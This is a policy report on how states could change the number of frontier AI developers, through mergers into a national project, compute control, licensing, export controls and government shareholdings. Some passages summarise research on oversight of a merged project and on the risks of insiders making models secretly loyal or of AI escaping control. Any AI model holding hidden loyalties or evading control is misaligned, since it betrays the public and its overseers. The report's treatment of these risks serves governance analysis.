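# State actions that could change the number of frontier AI developers

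## Who the frontier developers are and how a state can change their number

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains, largely from its own work, artificial intelligence (AI) models at or close to the highest capability then available. Between three and ten organisations qualify in late 2026, depending on how close to that level their models must be, and all of them are American or Chinese. A state can shrink or enlarge the group by merging or buying developers, forbidding the release of a model, blacklisting a company, or controlling the chips and researchers on which every developer depends. The size of the group affects how hard developers race one another and determines how many organisations will hold the technology if it reaches transformative capability, meaning AI that can do most of the work of leading experts, including AI research, with effects on the scale of an industrial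 revolution.

The unit to count is the lineage, the series of models that one developer builds, each drawing on the code, data and methods of the last. Anthropic's Claude models form one lineage and OpenAI's GPT models another, so the number of lineages is normally the number of frontier developers. Adapting someone else's model does not create a new lineage. Many companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reported more than 100,000 derivatives of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, all of which belong to the Qwen lineage.

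It is harder to decide whether a developer counts as separate if it distils, meaning that it trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies have accused several Chinese rivals of doing this on a large scale. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese developers also publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. On that evidence, the Chinese developers count as separate lineages, but not wholly independent ones, because a developer that relies on a rival's outputs loses something if the rival closes or cuts off access.

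### The developers in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading frontier AI developers. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), published on 18 November by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks Google's newest model third on an index of nine tests, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published a day earlier, put Fable 5.2 first. Other tests rank the top models differently. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first, using 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law.

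Meta, with its Muse models, and SpaceXAI, with Grok, are the next two American companies. In its 4 September ranking of developers, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Meta third and SpaceXAI fourth, followed by the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, with Google only seventh. The chipmaker Nvidia also trains models, but its best open-weight model scored about half as high as the leading models in October.

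China has more developers near the frontier than the United States, partly because of how the Chinese state directs and finances them. Luong's partial list of the top Chinese developers includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), MiniMax and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models). The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three more big companies, from other parts of the technology industry, that have started building their own language models. It likens them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. All seven developers in the September ranking are from the United States or China. The two main blocs (groups of states that share technology and security policy) are therefore China and the United States with its allies. Some forecasters expect each bloc to end up with a single developer.

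How far Chinese developers trail American ones depends on how the gap is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that they have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model that led in those years was American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

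Test scores disagree far more. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, from Stanford University's AI Index. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Yet Shen (2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking ability that month, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its tests with harder ones, most of them private, and the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The leader scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, and the best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai 32 each. Private tests deserve more weight, since developers cannot tune their models to questions they have never seen. By that measure, the strict count is three, and the Chinese developers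 qualify only if "close" is read generously.

The number of frontier developers also changes a good deal without state action. In early June only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 points on the index as it then stood. By mid-July six developers did, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), and company launches account for the whole rise. Google's position was just as unstable. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 September that Google's best model ranked tenth and that its promised flagship had not appeared. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) places Google back among the top three on 30 September, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) places Google briefly first on 28 October. Evidence that a state action changed the number has to show an effect distinguishable from swings like these.

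### What a developer needs to stay in the group

A developer needs permission, computing power, money and people. Losing any of them for long enough will push it out.

Permission means the legal freedom to train models, release them, sell them and buy from suppliers. Most developers have it by default, but a licensing regime would require them to get government approval before training or releasing certain models. Foreign governments can withhold permission too. In January 2025 the United States put Z.ai on its Entity List, which bars American companies from exporting to the listed organisations without a licence. Z.ai still ranked sixth in the world twenty months later, so a restriction by one foreign government is not necessarily enough to remove a developer from the frontier.

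People matter because they know methods that no one has written down. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, adding another developer. The supply of researchers is also international. According to Chan, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

Two simple rules can describe the effects of computing power and money. They help show whether a state action would raise or lower the number of frontier developers, but they are too simplified to predict exact numbers well.

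The k rule compares developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If the leader's training compute is T, another developer counts as frontier when its own is at least T/k. With k = 3, a developer needs at least a third of the leader's compute. There is some empirical support for this choice. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about seven models a year fall within half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) of the largest training run, and about 15 within a factor of ten. These are medians with wide error bands. They also count models rather than developers, and one developer may train two or three of the seven, so the number of developers is probably lower. The paper also finds that the number of models within a fixed ratio of the leader stays roughly steady from year to year, while the number above any fixed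 FLOP threshold grows faster and faster. A law with a fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more models, even if the number close to the leader never changed.

The rule works badly across borders. Luong gives 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest American model of 2025 in her comparison, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese one, a 33-fold gap. With k = 3, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^26, eleven times what Alibaba used, and China would have no frontier developer. Yet Chinese models lag by seven or eight months in capability, which seems too short for a 33-fold gap in compute. According to Chan, Chinese developers make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods, distillation, smuggled hardware and computing power rented abroad. The rule is more reliable within one country, where developers work with similar chips and methods.

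The second rule is that revenue and costs limit the number of developers. Suppose a market brings in yearly revenue R, N developers share it equally, and staying at the frontier costs each of them C a year. Each earns R/N, which has to cover C, so the market supports at most R/C developers. If R is $200 billion and C is $40 billion, to use invented figures, the market supports at most five. If C doubles and R stays the same, R/C falls to 2.5 and the market supports at most two. When costs rise faster than revenue, the market will support fewer developers even if no government acts.

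Some developers will do better than this ratio implies and others worse, because revenue is never equally shared, investors may cover losses for years, and Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising. According to Chan's testimony, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese spenders, planned a little over $53 billion across three years. R/C is best read as a limit on how many developers can last, and is of little use for predicting which ones will still be in business next year.

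### How the number falls and rises

If a country has five developers whose training runs use 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2 units of compute, then with k = 3 the bar is 3.3 units, and the top three count as frontier developers.

A merger can reduce the number of frontier developers. If the state joins the two largest and they pool their chips in a single run of 18 units, the bar rises to 6. The developer with 5 units then drops out even though it has lost no chips, and the count falls from three to one. Exclusion is more direct. If the state refuses the 5-unit developer permission to operate, two remain. Starvation has the same result more slowly, as a developer keeps its permission but loses chips, customers or staff until it can manage only 3 units.

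Subsidies can raise the number of frontier developers. If public money or public chips lift the fourth developer from 3 units to 4, the count rises to four. New companies can also enter, as the three Chinese newcomers hope to. The least obvious way to raise the number is to hold back the leader. If the law limits every training run to 6 units, the five developers stand at 6, 6, 5, 3 and 2, the bar drops to 2, and all five count, although none has become more capable. This increase lasts only as long as the limit does.

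The table sorts the main state actions by the need they affect first. The last column shows whether an action's initial effect is to raise or lower the number of developers, though other effects may later outweigh the initial one.

| State action | Need it touches first | First push on the number of lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Merging developers into a national project, a single state-directed programme | All four | Down |
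| Nationalization (transfer of a company to state ownership) without a merger | Money | None |
| Licensing regime for new models | Permission | Down if it shuts out followers, up if it delays the leader |
| Blacklisting a developer, or steering defense contracts | Permission to sell, money | Down if the lost sales are large |
| Export controls on chips, which may then leave the country only with government permission | Computing power | Down in the country cut off |
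| Chinese state direction and finance | Money, computing power, permission | Either way |
| Compute cap, a legal ceiling on computing power | Computing power | Up |
| Joint project among allied states | Money, computing power, people | Up by one, if it reaches the frontier |
| Immigration rules | People | Down where the door closes, up where researchers go instead |

### A new owner is not a new count

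Ownership and model lineages can change separately. xAI, the company that built Grok 4, now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX and is called SpaceXAI, but the number of lineages did not change because the Grok models have continued through versions 4.5 and 4.7. Until 2023, Google's parent company owned two research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which each trained their own large language models. That April it combined them into Google DeepMind, which went on to build Gemini, so two lineages became one under the same owner.

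The same distinction applies when the new owner is a government. If a state buys every share in a developer but leaves its staff, chips and training runs alone, the number of developers does not change. Soft nationalization, in which a state gains control over private developers through contracts, reviews and security rules without taking ownership, also leaves the number unchanged as long as the developers keep training separately. Even a true merger does not lower the number immediately. Two companies can legally become one on the day they sign, but their lineages stay separate until one team stops building on its own code and data.

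## Merging the American developers into one national project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission used AGI to mean AI that is at least as good as people in every kind of thinking and beats the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American security, and it can only advise.

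Despite its name, the Commission's proposal would not merge any developers. It asked Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX" rating for the goods that AI development needs. DX is the higher of two priority ratings in American defense procurement, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before lower-rated and commercial ones.

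Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. Kuiken noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also used contracts with industry. But the Manhattan Project's contractors did different jobs from one another. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and neither had a bomb programme of its own to give up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all make the same kind of product, so contracts with all three would leave three better-funded lineages. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more broadly that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

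Two years later, no such programme exists, and every American developer still trains its own models. The closest thing the government has built is the Genesis Mission.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it and aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Commission wanted a different project, a race to build AGI.

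Genesis relies on several developers. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) among those that had signed memorandums of understanding by December 2025. The department also said that anything the mission produced would be "architecture-agnostic", which should keep it from depending on one company's technology.

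By July 2026 the mission had a consortium whose members included all 17 national laboratories and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic bodies (Department of Energy, 2026). The department valued the partners' commitments at more than $800 million, including money, computing power, cloud services and access to models. In effect, the developers are lending government scientists a small part of their resources while still deciding for themselves what to train.

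The Genesis Mission is small by the industry's standards. The $5 billion reported by Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, is under 1% of the $650 billion that four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026, by Chan's count. The mission also spreads its effort widely, with 297 projects in the first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Its budget has still caused friction. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, was disputing reports in November that the department had diverted other research funds to it.

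GovCIO Media (2026) reported that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, summed up the approach as "let's make a business deal that works for industry and government". Such deals don't change the number of developers. They might make a later merger easier, because officials and company staff get used to working together, but they give the government no say over a company's training runs.

### What the law allows

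A merger would require putting the developers' computing power, staff, code and trained models under one management. Buying shares in the developers, an idea that Trump welcomed in June 2026 according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), would not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists how a national project could absorb other developers as a question that still needs work.

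The most obvious legal tool for a national project is the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the president can require a company to accept contracts needed for national defense and to perform them before all other work. An administration could order OpenAI to train a model for the government, or order a cloud company to serve a national project before its other customers. President Biden made milder use of the Act in his 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

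The government can buy work from developers through orders under the Act, but these orders do not change who owns the developers. The Act also excludes employment contracts, so the president cannot use it to assign a researcher to a project. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. Developers do not normally sell a model's weights (its trained parameters) or the code behind them, and nobody has tested in court whether the government could use the Act to demand them.

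The Act might matter more for its power over computing, because it lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as well as place orders. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the government could use this authority to reserve so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could do a frontier training run. The other companies would remain separate and privately owned, but the outcome could be much the same as if the government had nationalized them. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

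The k rule shows roughly how much compute the government would have to take. The five imaginary developers have 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2 units of compute, or 28 in total. Suppose the government takes the same share, s, from each and puts it all into one training run. The project then has 28s, a rival needs a third of that to count as a frontier developer, and the largest remaining company has 10(1 − s). That company stops being a frontier developer when 10(1 − s) is less than 28s/3, which happens when s is above about 52%. The government could therefore leave every company with nearly half its chips and still own the only frontier developer in the country. It would need to take more if its project used the chips less efficiently than the companies did, which is quite likely at first.

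Taking half the supply would test the limits of the president's authority under the Act, though. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without causing real hardship to civilian buyers. AI chips might meet those conditions, but hospitals, banks and thousands of other businesses rent computing power from the same data centers and would have good reason to sue.

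Seizing the chips outright would be harder still. The Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Other statutes allow the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but legislators wrote them with factories in mind, and it is unclear whether a data centre would qualify.

The government could also take the companies themselves. The Fifth Amendment permits it to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, and the Supreme Court has read both "private property" and "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), it accepted economic development as a public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that trade secrets can count as property, so the government could presumably take model weights and training methods with compensation.

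The amendment only sets conditions on a taking, however, and the president needs authority from another source. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress.

The US government has used a statute to merge competitors before. In December 1917 Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law, and federal officials ran the rival companies as a single system. The owners received guaranteed payments and got their railways back in March 1920. AI developers would be much harder to separate again, because railway companies could reclaim their own track, but nobody could divide code and models by original developer after two years of joint training.

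The price would also be high and hard to set. Compensation is normally based on market value, and investors value the leading developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, largely because of profits they expect in the future. Courts have little evidence for valuing a technology that could be worth many times more within a few years, or be obsolete.

None of these powers lets the government force researchers to work on the national project. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, so anyone who disliked the project could resign and take their knowledge elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. If the government merged the companies without controlling computing power, researchers who left might soon start a new developer outside the merger.

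### Voluntary merger and antitrust law

Developers could also agree to merge. That would spare the government a fight over seizures, and more of the staff would probably stay. OpenAI promised something similar in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. But OpenAI would decide when that had happened, and companies with this much money at stake are unlikely to volunteer.

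Antitrust law would be an obstacle even if the developers were willing to merge. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of two of the three leading developers would be easy to challenge. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, so developers that stayed separate could also break the law by agreeing to divide up research or slow down together.

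Even if a friendly administration declined to sue, state governments and private parties could bring their own cases. The Supreme Court confirmed in *California v. American Stores* (1990) that they may ask a court to break up a merger that has already gone through. Only an act of Congress would give the companies firm protection. The Defense Production Act provides a weaker defence against antitrust claims, for companies that cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, but applying it to a full merger would be new.

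These limits became a practical concern in 2026, when some developers' leaders began publicly to support slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The suit may well fail, since executives can share an opinion without having made an agreement. But if public statements can get a company sued, its lawyers are unlikely to let it discuss pooling chips and staff with a rival.

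A complete merger looks unlikely before AI becomes transformative, because the legally secure ways of doing it require Congress to pass a law. Controlling computing power is a more plausible way for the federal government to reduce the number of developers to one quickly, since a president could issue the orders under an existing statute before the courts ruled on them.

### A design for a single project

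In a report drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, Hastings-Woodhouse assumes the merger happens, without judging whether it is likely or wise, and considers how to make the resulting project less dangerous. The report starts from the premise that nobody yet knows how hard it will be to get AI systems more capable than people to behave as intended, a problem known as alignment. It recommends that the project keep measuring that difficulty, stay willing to abandon the race if alignment looks too hard, and plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI arrives.

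Most of the design is meant to get bad news to people who can act on it. Technical staff would report regularly, perhaps quarterly, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method, would also trigger a report. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the companies' own rules as a precedent for this: OpenAI retests its models after a twofold increase, Anthropic after a fourfold one and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one.

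The report suggests an emergency system modelled on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The report also suggests a formal dissent channel, where staff with safety concerns could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

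The reports would go to the project's leaders, to internal auditors and to a separate team that estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A board of technical experts would sit above all three, with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training of new models. Both the leadership and the technical staff could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Another division would track rival countries' progress and prepare for crises, such as the theft of a model or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The project would also research ways to verify international limits on AI and have rules on how far AI systems may take over its own research.

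Separate companies could adopt nearly all of this. They also now have competitors with the skill and commercial motive to find fault with their models, which a single project would lack. The board is meant to fill that gap, but it would depend on the same government that ran the project. It would also need a statute. Control of computing power is appealing because a president might achieve it without one, so the fastest kind of merger is also the most likely to begin without a board.

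### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares the two arrangements in detail. They find it very unclear whether merging would do more good than harm, but their tentative best guess is that it would do more harm.

One argument for merging the American developers is that it would end the domestic race, in which fear of losing to a competitor gives a developer a reason to skimp on safety. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but expect the benefit to be modest, because teams inside one project can also race each other and regulation could restrain a race between companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because rivals scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and try to win over customers who want a safer product.

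Having fewer developers might also reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose each developer of AGI has a 5% chance of losing control of it, and a single failure would be catastrophic. With five independent developers, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, compared with 5% for one project. These numbers are invented, and independence is doubtful. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one model may well be present in all of them, in which case five developers would be little riskier than one. A merged project might also have a failure risk above 5% if it moved faster or faced less outside criticism. The argument is strongest if the main danger is that one company will be careless.

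Pooling could also lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. With the same five developers, a merger would raise the largest training run from 10 units to 28. If the largest runs grow about fivefold a year, that increase equals nearly eight months of progress, which is about the entire current lead as estimated by Epoch AI and CAISI. The gain would come only once, and a merger that disrupted research for eight months would cancel it.

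Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging the American developers would, on balance, intensify the race with China. China might respond by merging its own developers, possibly more easily than the United States could. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than separate companies. Leaders who had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also struggle to explain why the project should pause.

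Security is probably the best argument for merging. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without paying to train it, and if several developers have similar models, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them and better access to government protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that developers may be unable to keep out determined states without government help.

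But the government could help several companies with security, or force them to meet a high standard. A single project would also be a more valuable target and draw more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive. They say they are not security experts and that this is one of the points they could be wrong about.

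They oppose a merger because it would concentrate power. A sole developer would have no domestic rival able to expose its misconduct and no commercial pressure to sell its best models to the public. It would also be closer to the government, because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other developers. Insiders could more easily make the project's models secretly loyal to them, because fewer outside experts would be in a position to notice. In the worst case, a small group could use the models to take control of the country and keep it.

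The project could be designed to guard against this. It could do only the basic training and safety testing, and let many private companies adapt its models and sell them. Congress could also restrict the project's lobbying and media investments. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last. Companies in a competitive market have to sell good products to stay in business, but a monopoly's obligations are a matter of policy, and a later government can drop them.

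Barnett and Scher also oppose a national project, for somewhat different reasons. They rate its risk of misuse as low, compared with high if the government keeps its light-touch approach to private developers. But they rate the risks of war and of locking in a bad regime as high under a national project and medium under the light-touch approach, and the risk of losing control of AI as high under both. These ratings are their judgments, and they apply to a project that also seeks control over AI development worldwide, which a merger need not do. Barnett and Scher would prefer an international halt to either arrangement.

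The weight each danger deserves depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% has more reason to favor merging, provided that a merged project would be more careful, and less reason to worry about who ends up in charge of an AI that may obey nobody. Hadshar and Davidson also say they would reconsider if regulation proved unable to restrain competing companies, or if China turned out to lack the chips to speed up. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

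## Government ownership of AI companies without a merger

A government can own part of every developer without combining any of them. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI each proposed a version of this for the American companies. Their aim was to give the public a share of AI's profits, not to change the number of developers. But shares usually carry votes, and an owner with votes in several competitors could influence how many of them keep training frontier models.

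### The three proposals

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. It would impose a one-off tax that companies pay in newly issued shares, leaving the government with half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. The tax would apply to every class of share in proportion, so the government would get half the votes as well as half the value. A founder with 60% of the votes would keep 30%.

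A seven-member commission, with at most four members from any one party, would cast the government's votes and fill as many board seats as those votes could win. Its goals would include worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, and its directors could pursue them even if that reduced profit. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies make no profit now, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

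Trump's idea is much vaguer. On 5 June he told reporters that the public could receive "pieces" of AI companies and become a partner in them, as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. The White House had published no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

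OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April. By early July, it was discussing a plan with the Trump administration in which each leading American developer would put 5% of its shares into a special investment vehicle, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would be worth about $43 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

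| | Sanders's stock tax | Trump's public stakes | OpenAI's public fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 50% | Not stated; industry estimates run from 1% to 5% | About 5% |
| Votes | Half of all votes, and board seats | Not stated | Not stated |
| Companies covered | Those with AI sales above $200 million a year, including chip and data center companies | Trump has named no fixed list | OpenAI and other leading developers, if they agree |
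| Status in December 2026 | In a Senate committee | No published terms | No announced deal |

The industry estimates come from Fortune (2026). In August, BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, listed one sponsor for the Sanders bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee in June. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first.

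### How shares could change the number

If a government held a non-voting stake in every AI company, the number of developers would not change, because no company would lose chips, staff or cash.

Sanders's tax would not take cash from a company either, but it would make raising money more expensive. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. Suppose a company that has already paid the tax wants to sell a sixth of itself to new investors. Normally, each existing owner's percentage would shrink by a sixth. Under the bill, the government would keep its half, so the private owners' percentages would shrink by a third. This would matter most to developers that depend on investors' money, such as OpenAI, whose internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The rule also covers shares that companies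 issue as pay, which many developers use to attract researchers.

The bill's less noticed rule on separating AI from other businesses might change the number of frontier developers more than its tax would. Companies with both kinds of business would have 90 days to split them, and no company in another line of business could own the AI part. Alphabet and Meta could then no longer own an AI developer and cover its losses with advertising revenue. Google's AI group could probably keep the data centers that Google rents to other companies, because the bill treats these as an AI business. Meta's AI group would have less income of its own, and might stop developing frontier models if outside investors did not replace the advertising money.

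If the government owned a stake in only one developer, it could favor that developer over others. OpenAI wants its rivals to match its offer of a 5% stake, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as not taking part. If only OpenAI gave shares, the government would own part of one company while deciding what that company's competitors may release. The timing of the offer has already attracted suspicion. Tom's Hardware pointed out that news of the talks came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

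Money alone would give the government little reason to favor an AI company it partly owns. A decision that raised OpenAI's value by a tenth would add about $4 billion to a 5% stake, which is very little compared with federal spending of around $7 trillion a year. Political reasons might be stronger, since a president who had promised voters a share in AI would not want that share to lose value. The American Action Forum, in *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*, warns that businesses might also choose a government-backed AI product for its political advantages. Rival developers would then lose revenue, and the weakest might eventually be unable to pay for frontier training.

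The same think tank worries most about a government with directors on every board. The Clayton Act forbids one person from serving as a director of two competitors, because that person could get them to stop competing. Different people could represent the government at each company, but they would all answer to the same owner, which might reasonably question paying for several similar training runs. Google's parent company combined Google Brain and DeepMind, but only after owning both for nine years.

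Sanders's bill guards against this by forbidding the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies or have that effect. The commission would also hold exactly half the votes, so it could block a decision but would need at least one other shareholder to pass one.

The bill's ban on coordination conflicts with Sanders's goal of letting the public slow AI down. If the commission blocked the next big training run at every developer, it would be coordinating competitors, which the bill forbids. If it blocked the run at only one developer, that developer would fall behind and might leave the frontier. A court would probably have to decide how much the commission could slow AI down.

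### The Intel stake

The nearest precedent is the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government converted subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that supports American chip factories, into 9.9% of the company at $20.47 a share. Intel's announcement described the holding as passive. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5%, but only if Intel's stake in its chip-making business falls below 51%. That condition discourages Intel from selling its factories, which helps keep a manufacturer in existence.

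By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, though Axios notes that chip stocks rose broadly in the same period. It is hard to tell whether the government has favored Intel. Nvidia, which needs federal permission for some of its exports, agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel a month after the government's deal with Intel. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had played no part in the investment.

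The government's stake in Intel supports the view that a passive stake leaves the number of competitors unchanged. It provides little evidence about whether the government would favor companies it partly owns, because Intel's main rivals in making advanced chips, TSMC and Samsung, are foreign. It provides no evidence about the effects of one owner holding voting shares in several competitors, because the government bought into only one company and gave up most of its influence. Intel was also struggling at the time. Stakes in the leading AI developers would be the first that the government has taken in an industry's most dominant companies, according to the American Action Forum.

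### Rescuing developers that fail

Government ownership could also preserve developers that would otherwise disappear. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over both companies if investors abandon them. They doubt that frontier AI will ever be a sound business, because models are expensive to train, go out of date within months and compete with similar models that other developers give away. Under their plan, national laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities like those that supply water and power would run the computers.

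Another $40 billion a year of public money would allow a third developer in the hypothetical $200 billion market, which could support only two at $80 billion each. That would be a large sum for Congress, a fifth of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say it now spends on research and development.

But the two lineages might not stay separate for long. Schneier and Sanders want scientific cooperation to replace competing training runs, and the simplest way to do that would be for both laboratories to work on one model. They would also bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service, and they accept that some staff would leave. If a laboratory lost the people who knew how to improve its models, it would soon stop being a frontier developer.

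It is unclear whether any developer will need rescuing. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter, with annualized revenue of nearly $47 billion in May. OpenAI's position looks less secure. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that both companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that already owned shares in a developer might find it harder to let it fail, but Senator Sanders's bill would forbid his fund from bailing one out.

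### Objections and replies

Two free-market think tanks, the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, oppose even partial government ownership. Cato's *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) argues that Sanders's tax would probably violate the constitutional rule on compensation for private property. It also argues that a shareholder cannot be a neutral regulator. Officials might go easy on a company in which the government had invested, or steer contracts towards it, and newcomers would struggle to compete. Huddleston and DeHaven add that it is too early to choose winners, since a government that had invested in search engines in 1998 might well have backed Yahoo.

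In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer similarly argues that an industry discovers which ideas work through competition, and that public ownership would leave officials to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. Thierer rejects small stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as outright ownership.

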